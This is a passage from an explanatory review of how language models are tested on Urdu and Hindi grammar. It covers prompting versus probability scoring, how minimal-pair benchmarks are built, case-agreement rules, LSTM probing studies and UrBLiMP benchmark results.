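Asking a model about a sentence tests more than its grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested six models both by asking them and by reading their probabilities, and reading probabilities nearly always worked at least as well. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the models' answers matched their probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) also compares the two methods and finds that the extra demands of a task can hide what small models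 know.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared probabilities with prompts on English sentences in 21 open models. Prompts gave better results in models with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and probabilities gave better results in smaller models.

Both methods were fairly accurate, but they often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Their results agreed at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model as well as they matched its own. This suggests that answering questions about grammar and predicting text draw on partly different knowledge, so a model could name the correct Urdu form when asked and still write the wrong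 one.

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, are harder to score by either method. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested such models from three families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Prompting worked only in large enough models, but it could be more reliable than probabilities for sentences unlike a model's usual style. For example, a model trained to write helpful replies may assign a low probability to an ordinary newspaper sentence even if its grammar is perfect.

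That might explain why base models often score higher. In Urdu, Adeeba and colleagues found that three of the four Gemma 3 base models they tested significantly outperformed their instruction-tuned versions. Jumelet and colleagues estimate that further training lowers accuracy by about three points across their languages. However, they tried placing the sentences in Gemma's chat format and saw no improvement, so a mismatch in style may not be the whole explanation, and the extra training could also have damaged the model's grammar.

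Closed models often do not provide the probabilities needed to compare two sentences, so researchers have to ask the model to judge them instead. Hu and Levy note that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities they needed from one of its models. *CxMP* (2026), an English test of grammatical constructions, uses probabilities for open models but asks GPT-5 which of two sentences is more likely. It randomises which sentence is labelled A, since a model may favour one label. Song and colleagues ask each question twice, with the sentences in opposite orders, and average the results.

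Even with these precautions, prompted scores aren't equivalent to probability scores. Adeeba and colleagues' best prompt for GPT-4o tells it to state the relevant grammar rule before choosing, so its 97.4% average can't be compared directly with the scores of open models tested without this step. It is also unclear whether the 70-billion-parameter threshold applies to Urdu, because a model may need more parameters or more Urdu training data to answer such questions well.

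### Where the test sentences come from

A pair is flawed if its "bad" sentence is acceptable, no matter how well it is scored. Different ways of making pairs tend to produce different kinds of mistakes.

Templates often produce odd and repetitive sentences. To limit the odd ones, Kryvosheieva and Levy labelled about 300 words in each language by meaning, so that, for example, only edible things could follow "eat". A program then combined the words into 1,000 sentence pairs for each test.

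Taktasheva and colleagues checked the Russian part of CLAMS, the translated agreement test described earlier, and judged 20% of its pairs implausible. Another 15% didn't isolate the grammatical point they were meant to test. Its 40,100 grammatical sentences contained only 126 different tokens.

Native speakers can catch some of these faults. Kryvosheieva and Levy showed speakers five pairs from each test and kept the test only if most speakers chose the intended sentence in at least four. Two of the Swahili tests failed this check.

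Treebanks provide natural sentences in which linguists have already marked the subject and verb. Jumelet and colleagues take one of these sentences, look up another form of the verb and substitute it. However, the new sentence may also be correct. Turkish speakers can say either *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* or *oğlanlar yürüyor* for "the boys are walking", with a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. If the original sentence has the plural verb, a model that prefers the singular would be scored as wrong even though both sentences are grammatical.

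To exclude optional agreement, Jumelet and colleagues count how often each kind of agreement occurs and drop a contrast if the match rate is significantly below 90%. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in their Dutch data but only 16.1% in Turkish. The filter works only with enough correctly annotated sentences. Rare forms are also a problem. Gallagher and Heyer, for example, needed a native speaker to supply extra ergative nouns. Treebanks are also often public, so a model may have seen the correct sentences in training.

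Ordinary text offers far more material for sentence pairs. Taktasheva and colleagues took Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books, analysed them with a program and applied editing rules written by linguists. People checked 2,350 of the pairs and found 94.35% valid. Some errors came from the automatic analysis, and others from edits that left the sentence acceptable. Edits can also leave Urdu sentences acceptable. *Vo* can mean "he" or "she", so changing *vo chalata hai* to *vo chalati hai* only changes the meaning from "he drives" to "she drives".

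Taktasheva and colleagues also removed sentences that the models seemed to have seen in training, which lowered most models' scores, in some cases by about 12%. Memorisation may explain part of that drop, but they acknowledge that the filter may also leave a higher share of sentences with rare words, which are harder anyway.

To test aspect, Adeeba and colleagues searched a treebank for habitual verbs followed by an auxiliary such as *raha* and replaced the auxiliary with *cuka*, which marks completion and can't follow a habitual verb. Where the treebank had too few examples, they searched about 735 million tokens of web text, tweets and news, and checked the results by hand.

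Experts can write pairs for constructions that are too rare or subtle for a program to find, but they rarely write many. One Tamil collection has 200 pairs for 20 paradigms, or ten each. Random guessing would get at least eight out of ten right about once in 18 attempts.

Experts' judgements can also differ from those of other speakers. Dentella and colleagues labelled sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but their participants judged such sentences grammatical 43% of the time, according to Hu, Mahowald and colleagues. Some models' "errors" on these sentences are therefore judgements that many English speakers share.

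These differences in construction affect results even when two tests cover the same topic. Taktasheva and colleagues ran multilingual models on several test collections, and accuracy on agreement differed between tests of the same language by up to 15 points in English, 20 in Chinese and 35 in Russian.

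## How do case, aspect and agreement work together in Urdu, and can a model learn the rule?

An Urdu verb agrees with the most prominent noun in its clause that has no case marker, and the subject ranks above the object. If the subject has no marker, the verb agrees with the subject. If the subject has a marker and the object doesn't, the verb agrees with the object. If both have markers, the verb is always masculine singular, which linguists call default agreement. Hindi follows the same rule, and many linguists describe the grammar of the two together as Hindi-Urdu.

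### Four combinations of markers

Kidwai's *A Case for Bare Accusatives in Hindi-Urdu* has a set of sentences that covers every combination. Sana is a woman and *kele*, "bananas", is masculine plural, so the verb's form shows which noun it agrees with.

| Subject | Object | Sentence | Verb form | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Bare | *Sana kele kha rahi hai*, "Sana is eating bananas" | Feminine singular | Sana |
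| Bare | *ko* | *Sana kelon ko kha rahi hai*, "Sana is eating the bananas" | Feminine singular | Sana |
| *ne* | Bare | *Sana ne kele khae the*, "Sana ate bananas" | Masculine plural | Bananas |
| *ne* | *ko* | *Sana ne kelon ko khaya tha*, "Sana ate the bananas" | Masculine singular | Neither |

In the last sentence, the verb agrees with neither the feminine Sana nor the plural bananas. Butt gives an even clearer example of default agreement, *Nadya ne gari ko chalaya hai*, "Nadya has driven the car", where both nouns are feminine but the verb is masculine.

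The choice of nouns in a test matters. If Sana were a man, a masculine singular verb in the last sentence could be correct default agreement or mistaken agreement with the subject, and nobody could tell which from the verb.

A learner who always made the verb agree with the first noun would get the first two sentences right and the last two wrong. Agreeing with the nearest noun works only in the third. A better guess is to agree with the subject, or with the object if the subject has *ne*, but this still fails in the fourth sentence. Urdu and Hindi also have fairly free word order, so the first noun may not be the subject. A Hindi-speaking child aged three years and five months said *watchman ko ghari dikhayi mere papa ne* (watchman to watch showed my father ERGATIVE), "My father showed the watch to the watchman". The first and last nouns are both masculine, but the verb is correctly feminine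 because *ghari*, "watch", is the only bare noun.

### When *ne* and *ko* appear

*Ne* normally appears when the verb is both transitive and perfective. Kidwai points out that it doesn't appear in the future. A few verbs are exceptions to the rule. In Butt's example, *Nadya kitab layi* ("Nadya brought a book"), the verb is transitive and perfective, but there is no *ne*. Speakers have to learn individually that the verb "bring" doesn't take it.

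Some intransitive verbs allow a subject with or without *ne*. In *The Status of Case*, Butt and King contrast *Ram khansa*, "Ram coughed", with *Ram ne khansa*, which means that he coughed on purpose. Urdu also has compound verbs, in which a second, "light" verb adds a shade of meaning to the main one. Warsi and Tahir (2024) say in *Subject Case Marking in Urdu Unergative and Unaccusative Compound Verbs* that when the main verb is one like "cough", the subject takes *ne* if the light verb is transitive but not if it is intransitive.

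Case marking also varies by dialect. Some speakers in Lahore and Delhi say *Nadya ne zu jana hai* for "Nadya wants to go to the zoo" and *Nadya ko zu jana hai* for "Nadya has to go to the zoo". A test that counted the first as an error would penalise a model for following these speakers' usage.

Whether an object takes *ko* depends mostly on meaning. Butt and King report that animate objects almost always need it, and that it marks other objects as definite or specific, so *gari* is "a car" and *gari ko* is "the car". Kidwai notes that an object with *ko* is always specific, but a bare object can be specific or not. Removing *ko* therefore doesn't always make a sentence wrong. When it does, the cause may be agreement. If *ko* is removed from *Nadya ne gari ko chalaya hai*, the verb *chalaya* has to become the feminine *chalayi* to agree with the bare object *gari*.

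A direct object's position also affects whether it can take *ko*. In *Sana ne Omar ko khat bheja* ("Sana sent Omar a letter"), *khat* ("letter") can't take *ko*, but it can if it moves in front of *Omar*.

### Subjects with *ko*

*Ko* also marks subjects who experience something, as in *Mujhe yeh blog post pasand aya*, the earlier example about liking a blog post. The verb then agrees with the thing experienced. In Butt's *Nadya ko dar laga*, "Nadya was afraid", the verb is masculine because *dar*, "fear", is masculine. In Kidwai's *Sana ko Omar yad aya*, "Sana remembered Omar", the verb is masculine because it agrees with *Omar*. *Omar* can't take *ko* here, although a person's name needs it as the object of an ordinary transitive verb. A model that had learned only that *ko* follows objects would misread both sentences.

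Many Urdu verbs consist of a noun plus a word such as "do", which makes it harder to say which nouns a verb can agree with. Zhou and Wilson (2024), in *Modeling morphosyntactic agreement as neural search*, cite two examples with feminine nouns. In *Ila ne Mohan ki prashansa ki*, "Ila praised Mohan", the verb is feminine to agree with *prashansa*, "praise". But in *Ila ne Mohan ko yad kiya*, "Ila remembered Mohan", the verb has the masculine default form, even though *yad*, "memory", has no case marker. Speakers have to know which of these nouns can control agreement.

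Sentences that equate two people, such as "For today, I am him", are another complication. *Copular agreement in Hindi-Urdu* (Bhatt and Bhatia, 2023) shows that the general rule is not enough to account for them.

### Oblique forms and honorific plurals

In *Number, Honor, and Agreement in Hindi-Urdu*, Bhatt and Davis list the oblique forms of "boy" and "girl" next to the direct forms, which have no marker after them.

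| Meaning | Direct | Oblique |
|---|---|---|
| boy | *larka* | *larke* |
| boys | *larke* | *larkon* |
| girl | *larki* | *larki* |
| girls | *larkiyan* | *larkiyon* |

*Larke* means "boys" on its own but "boy" before *ne*, so a reader needs the next word to tell whether it is singular or plural. Most masculine nouns that end in *-a* follow this pattern. Other masculine nouns and feminine nouns have the same direct and oblique forms in the singular, so a test of the singular oblique has to use nouns like *larka*. Adjectives behave similarly. *Lamba*, "tall", becomes *lambe* before an oblique masculine noun, while the feminine *lambi* never changes.

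The marker doesn't have to be right next to the noun. In Butt and King's example *Yasin ne kutte aur ghore ko dekha hai* ("Yasin saw the dog and the horse"), a single *ko* requires the oblique on both nouns, even though two words separate it from *kutte* ("dog").

Urdu can use plural agreement to show respect for one person. "Mina is tall" is *Mina lambi hai*, but with the respectful *ji* after her name the verb has to be plural, *Mina ji lambi hain*. Bhatt and Davis add that speakers can leave out *ji* and show respect through the plural alone, as in *Ram lambe hain*. *Ram lamba hai* is also correct but doesn't show respect, so the two would make a faulty minimal pair.

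Hindi also distinguishes three pronouns for "you": the low form *tu*, the middle form *tum* and the honorific *ap*. As Sinha explains in *Singular tum is not plural*, honorific phrases always take plural agreement, even when they refer to one person.

### A small network trained on Hindi

Two studies have used small research models and Hindi data to test whether a neural network can learn the agreement rule. They can show that the rule is learnable, but not whether a current chatbot has learned it.

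Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025), in *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that processes one token at a time and updates a running summary of the text so far. In this network, the summary is a list of 650 numbers per layer. Ozaki and colleagues took Hindi text from Wikipedia and the web, used a program to split words into stems and endings, and kept the 30,000 most frequent pieces. This gave them about 246 million tokens. They used 70% for training and the rest for checking the model.

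They then generated 320,000 sentence beginnings, each with a subject, an object of the opposite gender and a verb stem. Most make little sense, so that the network can't rely on meaning. The next token should be an ending that shows gender. After *Kumar ne ek mata chhor-* (Kumar ERGATIVE one mother leave-), the ending should be feminine to agree with *mata*.

Ozaki and colleagues looked at four types of ending: the habitual, the infinitive and two versions of the perfective. They added up the probabilities of the four masculine endings and of the four feminine ones, and counted the network as correct if the right gender had the higher total. Comparing single pairs of endings could be unfair, because each verb takes only one version of the perfective and a bare subject rules out both.

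The network was right 81.2% of the time. Chance is 50%, but simple strategies do better. Four combinations of markers and two arrangements of gender make eight kinds of item. Always agreeing with the first noun gives the right answer in five of them, and so does always choosing the masculine.

### Separating knowledge from a preference for the masculine

To allow for a preference for one gender, Ozaki and colleagues also report the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

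d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of masculine items for which the network chose the masculine, and F is the share of feminine items for which it wrongly did the same. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a network chose the masculine 90% of the time regardless of the sentence, H and F would both be 90% and d′ would be 0. If it was right 84% of the time for both genders, d′ would be about 2. The LSTM's overall d′ was 1.73, so it had learned to distinguish masculine from feminine items.

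| Subject | Object | Verb should agree with | Correct when masculine | Correct when feminine | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Bare | Subject | 78.0% | 60.6% | 1.04 |
| Bare | *ko* | Subject | 99.5% | 71.2% | 3.16 |
| *ne* | Bare | Object | 84.4% | 82.8% | 1.96 |
| *ne* | *ko* | Neither (default) | 91.6% | – | – |

In the first row, for example, H is 78.0% and F, the share of feminine items that the network got wrong, is 39.4%. Their z values are 0.77 and −0.27, and the difference between them is 1.04.

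The third row is the strongest evidence that the network had learned more than a shortcut. A network that always agreed with the first noun would score 0% there, and one that always chose the masculine would score 0% on the feminine items. The 91.6% for default agreement is much weaker evidence because the correct answer in these items is always masculine, so a network that favoured the masculine could score highly without having learned the rule. The lack of feminine answers also makes d′ impossible to calculate.

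The network did worst when neither noun had a marker, although this looks like the simplest pattern. Adding *ko* to the object raised d′ from 1.04 to 3.16, even though the verb agrees with the subject either way. A bare object may therefore interfere with agreement, much as "cabinets" does in English sentences about "the key to the cabinets". The test items may also contribute, because some have people as bare objects, and Urdu and Hindi speakers nearly always use *ko* for people. That can't be the whole explanation, since the network did better in the third row, which has the same kind of object.

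These scores cover only gender. The totals include habitual endings, which are ungrammatical after *ne*, so the network could be counted as correct even when it predicts the wrong aspect. The Urdu benchmark by Adeeba and colleagues tests agreement separately from aspect, using pairs in which the faulty verb agrees with the subject instead of the object.

Children learning Hindi also overuse the masculine. In *Verb Agreement in Hindi and its Acquisition*, Pareek, Kidwai and Eisenbeiss had 21 children in the Delhi region, aged three to five, describe pictures. The children left out a required *ne* in only 15 of 580 perfective sentences. They made 56 agreement errors in the perfective, 44 of which had a masculine verb in place of a feminine one, but they never made the verb agree with a subject that had *ne*. In most of their 37 errors in the progressive, where the subject is bare, the verb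 matched the object's gender, even when the object had *ko*. The children seemed to master the markers before they fully learned how the markers affect verb agreement.

### Finding case inside the network

Ozaki and colleagues next asked whether the network's running summary contains a usable record of the case markers. They adapted a method used on English in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023). Hao found where BERT, a masked model, encodes whether a subject is singular or plural, and reversed that information. BERT conjugated 91% of verbs correctly before the reversal and up to 85% incorrectly after it.

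For *ne*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of sentence beginnings, save its list of numbers just after the subject, and note whether the subject had *ne*.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by a weighted sum of the numbers. If this works, the information is encoded linearly. One can picture each list as a point in space, with the *ne* sentences on one side of a flat boundary and the others on the opposite side. The weights give the direction that leads from one side to the other.
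3. Remove everything that lies along this direction, then train another classifier on what remains, in case the information is spread over several directions.
4. Take new sentences, stop the network after the subject, move its numbers to the opposite side, and let it continue to the verb.

For a list of numbers x and a single direction b of length 1, the change is:

x′ = x − α(x · b)b

Here x · b measures how far x lies along the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose x · b is 3. An α of 1 reduces it to 0, which erases the information, and an α of 2 flips it to −3. Ozaki and colleagues report results for an α of 5, which pushes it to −12, and say that lower values gave similar results. In each of 50 rounds, they used 6,400 items to find the directions and the other 313,600 to test the effect.

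If the network uses this information, reversing it should make the network treat a bare subject as if it had *ne*, and vice versa. The same test for *ko* used the numbers just after the object.

| Sentence | Marker reversed | Expected change in agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare subject, bare object | *ne* | From subject to object | Switched, with d′ below 0 |
| Bare subject, object with *ko* | *ne* | From subject to default | Fell to chance, as expected |
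| Subject with *ne*, bare object | *ne* | From object to subject | Fell only to about chance |
| Bare subject, either object | *ko* | None | Stayed above chance |
| Subject with *ne*, bare object | *ko* | From object to default | Stayed with the object |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the network encodes both markers linearly and uses them to determine agreement. The evidence is reasonable for *ne*, where two of the three results matched the predictions and the third partly did. The evidence for *ko* is poor, because reversing it should have changed agreement in only one of the patterns, and there the verb still agreed with the object. Agreement did not change in the other patterns, as predicted, but the same would be expected if the reversal had failed.

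Ozaki and colleagues acknowledge that even the results for *ne* need a further check, because they didn't try reversing randomly chosen directions. If doing so disrupted agreement just as much, the effect would have nothing to do with case.

They also tested when the network uses *ne*. It could work out what the marker means for agreement as soon as it has read the subject and then discard the marker, or it could store the marker until it reaches the verb. To find out, they reversed *ne* after the object instead of straight after the subject. This still changed the verb's agreement, though by less, so they concluded that information about the subject's case lasts beyond the subject.

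They call this conclusion very weak on its own because they don't know how large the effect would be in a network that decided early. The result is also ambiguous, because in every test item the subject has *ne* exactly when the verb should not agree with it. What remains after the object might be a decision already made not to agree with the subject, rather than a memory of *ne*.

### Building the search into the model

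Zhou and Wilson started from a theory of grammar instead. Many linguists think of agreement as a search through the structure of the sentence for a suitable noun for the verb to agree with. If there is none, the verb takes its default form. Zhou and Wilson built a small neural model that can do only this.

The model's input is a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on, with labels for part of speech, case, gender and number. All of the model's attention starts on the verb. At each step, the attention moves along the connections, and more of it goes to words whose labels have higher weights, which the model learns from examples. Some can also go to an extra "default" point. After three steps, the verb takes the gender and number of the word or default point where the attention has ended up.

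The learned weights resemble the rule in a grammar book. In one trained model, a noun without a marker had a weight of 7.96, a noun with *ko* had −4.55, and a noun with *ne* had −6.58. Subjects also had a higher weight than objects.

Zhou and Wilson compared the search model with two small transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Both transformers received the same labels as the search model, with the words in their usual order. One had the whole sentence except the agreement it had to predict, and the other had only the words before that agreement.

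| Test | Search model | Transformer, whole sentence | Transformer, earlier words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi treebank | 92.4% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Artificial sentences, 1,000 training examples | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Artificial sentences, 98 training examples | 98.9% | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Artificial sentences with added relative clauses | 99.7% | 79.7% | 80.2% |

On real sentences, the search model had no clear advantage. A whole-sentence transformer that was also given the dependencies between words reached 94.2%, higher than the search model. The last row shows the main difference. Zhou and Wilson trained the models on sentences without relative clauses, then added such clauses to some of the test sentences. The extra nouns caused errors in the transformers, which had scored almost perfectly without them. This suggests they had learned shortcuts that happened to work on simpler sentences.

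The search model can also handle agreement across clauses. In *Vivek ne kitab parhni chahi*, "Vivek wanted to read the book", the main verb *chahi*, "wanted", is feminine because of *kitab*, "book", the object of "read". In a sentence of this type, most of the attention moved from the main verb to the infinitive and then to the infinitive's object. This agreement is optional, and *Vivek ne kitab parhna chaha*, with default forms, is also correct.

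The comparison with a language model is limited, however, because the search model's labelled tree already specifies that *kitab* is feminine and which noun is the subject, whereas the LSTM had to learn both from text. The artificial sentences also contain only the patterns in the grammar that Zhou and Wilson wrote to generate them. And because the search model usually selects a single noun, it can't yet handle subjects such as "Ram and Sita", where the verb's form depends on both.

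## What did the Urdu minimal-pair benchmark find, phenomenon by phenomenon?

UrBLiMP, the source of several of the Urdu pairs above, tests whether general-purpose language models have learned agreement and other parts of Urdu grammar. Adeeba and colleagues made 5,696 pairs covering ten phenomena and 19 paradigms, and tested 20 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best open model, Meta's Llama-3-70B, averaged 94.7%, and GPT-4o reached 97.4% with its best prompt. Results differ much more between paradigms than between these two models, from almost perfect on aspect to about 81% on the gender of verbs.

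### How the pairs were made and checked

Adeeba and colleagues chose some phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement, because most languages have them, and others, such as ergative subjects, because they are typical of Urdu. Each phenomenon also had to allow a clear contrast between two forms.

The sentences come from the Urdu treebank and the web, Twitter and news corpus described earlier. Adeeba and colleagues wrote a search pattern for each paradigm to find candidates in the corpus. The word-order pattern, for example, matches sentences that begin with *jo* ("which") and later contain *vo* ("that"). They read the results, discarded unsuitable sentences, corrected typing and spacing errors, and applied an editing rule. Most rules replace one form of a word with another, but the rule for *ko* deletes it and the rule for word order moves a noun.

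The paradigms differ greatly in size. One has 1,009 pairs, while word order has 101. Adeeba and colleagues don't list the sizes of the five oblique paradigms, but the total leaves about 1,400 pairs for them. The percentages are consistent with roughly 1,000 pairs for pronouns and 100 for each of the other four.

Seventeen native speakers, four of them linguists, checked a sample of 1,077 pairs, a little under a fifth of the collection. Each speaker practised on at least 20 pairs and then judged about 190, and at least three speakers judged each pair. On average, they chose the intended sentence 96.1% of the time. Adeeba and colleagues' abstract reports this figure as agreement between annotators, but it measures accuracy. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was high at 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

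The speakers only had to choose the better sentence. This matches the models' task, but it doesn't establish that the other sentence is unacceptable. Adeeba and colleagues describe their altered word orders as "ungrammatical or less acceptable", which is a weaker standard than the one for agreement.

### The scores

The table covers ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: four Gemma 3 base models from Google, two Llama 3 models, DeepSeek's retrained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, two Granite base models from IBM, and BLOOMZ.

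| Phenomenon | What the paradigm tests | Pairs | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | *raha*, not *cuka*, after a habitual verb | 400 | 99.6% | 97.5–100% |
| Dative object | *ko* after a noun | 160 | 94.3% | 86.3–100% |
| | *ko* after a pronoun | 131 | 95.1% | 90.2–99.2% |
| Ergativity | Perfective verb with a *ne* subject | 1,009 | 97.0% | 91.8–99.7% |
| | Verb agrees with a bare object | 200 | 86.1% | 75.5–94.0% |
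| | Default verb when the object has *ko* | 451 | 89.6% | 78.9–98.4% |
| Experiencer subject | *mujhe*, "to me", not *main*, "I" | 405 | 86.8% | 67.7–98.3% |
| Honorific | Plural verb for respect | 153 | 86.5% | 73.2–99.3% |
| Noun–adjective agreement | Gender of the adjective | 200 | 90.9% | 83.0–97.0% |
| Oblique forms | Masculine singular nouns | about 100 | 81.8% | 74.0–95.0% |
| | Adjectives | about 100 | 83.8% | 70.6–94.1% |
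| | Plural nouns | about 100 | 88.0% | 77.7–95.1% |
| | Pronouns | about 1,000 | 86.6% | 72.3–96.3% |
| | Verbs | about 100 | 98.5% | 97.1–100% |
| Participial relatives | Perfective participle before a noun | 301 | 84.6% | 79.1–92.7% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Gender | 267 | 80.9% | 67.0–92.5% |
| | Number | 206 | 86.4% | 70.9–97.1% |
| | Person | 305 | 83.5% | 53.4–95.1% |
| Word order | Position of a noun in a relative clause | 101 | 88.8% | 82.2–94.1% |

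### Aspect and *ne*

One of the aspect pairs starts from *Han, vo governor se milta raha tha*, "Yes, he had been meeting the governor", and replaces *raha* with the completion marker *cuka*. Adeeba and colleagues think models find this easy because habitual and completed forms rarely occur in the same clause. *Milta* and *cuka* are also next to each other, so a model could achieve the near-perfect scores just by learning that these two words don't go together, without understanding much else about aspect.

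The largest paradigm replaces the perfective *sunaya* with the habitual *sunata* after a *ne* subject. This is more demanding because the model has to connect the verb form with a marker that may be several words earlier. The ten models still averaged 97.0%, so they have largely learned that a subject with *ne* needs a perfective verb.

None of the ergativity pairs tests whether a model notices that *ne* is missing. This matters when a model writes its own sentences. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues had three newer models write Urdu stories in November 2025 for *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026). One of them, Qwen-3-Max, wrote *Zarin khamoshi se banduq niche rakh di*, "Zarin quietly put the gun down", without the *ne* that *Zarin* needs. It also used the habitual *nahata dhota*, "would bathe", in the middle of a series of completed actions. UrBLiMP's pairs don't cover either mistake, so a model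 could make both and still score well on its aspect and *ne* pairs.

### Agreement with the object

Models did less well when they had to work out which noun the verb agrees with. One of the pairs for bare objects is:

- *Ek kisan ne char ekar gandum boi* (one farmer ERGATIVE four acre wheat sowed-FEMININE), "A farmer sowed four acres of wheat".
- \**Ek kisan ne char ekar gandum boya* (one farmer ERGATIVE four acre wheat sowed-MASCULINE).

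The verb has to be feminine because *gandum*, "wheat", is feminine, but in the faulty sentence it agrees with the farmer. Average accuracy was 86.1%, almost 11 points lower than for the perfective after *ne*. The models were therefore better at recognizing the verb aspect that *ne* requires than its effect on agreement.

Adeeba and colleagues call the other agreement paradigm "differential object marking", but its pairs test default agreement. In *Akhir apa ne manjhli larki ko azmaya*, "In the end, elder sister tested the middle girl", both nouns have a case marker, so the verb is masculine singular although both people are female. The ungrammatical version has the feminine *azmayi*. The models averaged 89.6%.

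A general preference for masculine verbs could produce this result, as it could the LSTM's score on default agreement. It would also explain why Llama-3-8B got 97.3% of these pairs right but only 79.0% of the pairs with bare objects, where the right verb can be feminine, although Adeeba and colleagues don't report results by gender. Gemma 3 27B's scores were closer together, at 92.0% and 94.0%.

### Pairs with *ko*

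In the "dative object" examples, *ko* marks roles other than the direct object, although Adeeba and colleagues say the pairs test whether a model knows that a direct object needs *ko*. In the sentence about the guard who narrates the incident to Raja, *ko* marks Raja, the recipient, and the direct object is the incident. In the pronoun example, *aj mujh ko fursat hai* (today me to free-time is), "I have free time today", *ko* marks the person who has the free time, much as it marks someone who is afraid or remembers something.

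The scores of 94–95% may therefore reflect knowledge of *ko* in general more than knowledge of differential object marking. The length problem described earlier also applies, because the faulty sentences lack *ko*.

The experiencer pairs avoid most of this problem by changing a pronoun instead of deleting a marker. They contrast a form such as *mujhe*, "to me", with plain *main*, "I", or with an incomplete form such as *us* without *ko*. The ten models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with BLOOMZ at 67.7% and Llama-3-8B at 98.3%.

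Word order may explain some of the low scores. In the example about liking a blog post, the pronoun comes before *pasand aya*, the phrase that determines its form, so left-to-right models have the same difficulty here as they do with Georgian subjects that come before their verbs.

### Oblique forms

A typical oblique pair contrasts *bare sahib ne kaha*, "the big boss said", with the ungrammatical *bara sahib ne kaha*. *Ne* requires the adjective to change from *bara* to *bare*, but *sahib*, "boss", keeps the same form. The models averaged 83.8% on such adjectives and 81.8% on masculine singular nouns, compared with 98.5% on verbs.

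Left-to-right models face the same difficulty here as with experiencer pronouns, because *ne* comes after the adjective. Adeeba and colleagues find the errors striking because the words involved are close together, but their closeness does not remove this difficulty.

Adeeba and colleagues' tables are inconsistent with their statement that only Llama-3-70B and the DeepSeek model scored above 90% in this area. Alif, a model adapted for Urdu, also passed 90% on masculine nouns, scoring 92%. On adjectives, the only open models above 90% in the detailed tables were the 12B and 27B Gemma base models. These paradigms have only about 100 pairs each, so a score of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and modest differences between models may be due to chance.

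### Subject–verb agreement and the question of distance

The models did worse on subject-verb agreement than the English results would suggest. The ten models averaged 86.4% on number, 83.5% on person and 80.9% on gender, the lowest average in the table. One gender pair changes *jata* to *jati* in *aur us ka bap to shayad pagal ho jata* ("and his father might have gone mad"). One person pair changes *hun* ("am") to *ho*, the form used with "you", in *main ise shauq se parhta hun* ("I read it with passion"). Granite 2B got 53.4% of the person pairs right, about the same as guessing.

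Adeeba and colleagues conclude that models struggle with gender when the subject is far from the verb. They don't report accuracy at different distances, and their evidence consists of two sentences:

- *Faisal apne skul se khushi khushi ghar aya*, "Faisal came home happily from his school".
- *Ustani sabaq parha kar aram se kursi par baith kar soti*, "After teaching the lesson, the teacher would sit comfortably on a chair and sleep".

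Most of the models, including Llama-3-70B, got the sentence about the teacher wrong. Nine words separate "teacher" from its verb, *soti*, compared with six between "Faisal" and *aya*. But the teacher is a woman and Faisal is a man, so a model that favoured masculine verb forms would also fail on the teacher's sentence at any distance. Her sentence also contains two other verbs before *soti*. To test the claim about distance, Adeeba and colleagues would need to compare scores at several distances for each gender.

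Jumelet and colleagues found some evidence against it when they analysed what affected models' scores across the languages of MultiBLiMP. Greater distance between subject and verb didn't weaken the preference for the right form, but nouns in between that didn't match the subject did. Their analysis combines all the languages, so it doesn't rule out a distance effect in Urdu.

### The same models on MultiBLiMP's Urdu pairs

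MultiBLiMP has 550 Urdu pairs, all on subject–verb agreement. Adeeba and colleagues also tested their models on these pairs, and nearly all of them scored higher than on UrBLiMP's 778 agreement pairs. Llama-3-8B got 93.8% on MultiBLiMP and 76.6% on UrBLiMP. For the Gemma 3 27B base model, the gap was only about two points, 97.1% against 94.9%.

Adeeba and colleagues take the gap as a sign that their sentences are more complex, and one of their number pairs supports this. In *matka talash kiya to vo ghaib tha*, "when I looked for the pot, it was gone", the subject of *tha*, "was", is *vo*, which can mean "it" or "they". The plural *the*, "were", is wrong only because *vo* refers to the single pot in the previous clause, so matching the verb to the word before it isn't enough. This also makes the pair a less clean test, since "they were gone" would be fine if *vo* referred to something else.

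Native speakers chose the intended sentence in 95.7% of the agreement pairs they judged, so unclear pairs can't explain most of the gap. Distance isn't an obvious explanation either, since Jumelet and colleagues deliberately sampled sentences with a range of distances. The gap may exist because the two collections contain different proportions of the difficult kinds of agreement.

The scoring method also matters. On the same 550 pairs, Jumelet and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy for Llama-3-8B, about three points more than Adeeba and colleagues. Jumelet's team compared total probabilities instead of perplexities, and may also have used a different version of the model.

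The comparison table mistakenly swaps the UrBLiMP scores of IBM's two Granite base models, and those of the two instruction-tuned models, which could mislead readers about the effect of model size. The detailed results confirm that the larger base model did better, with 72.5% against 64.8%.

### Honorifics, participles and word order

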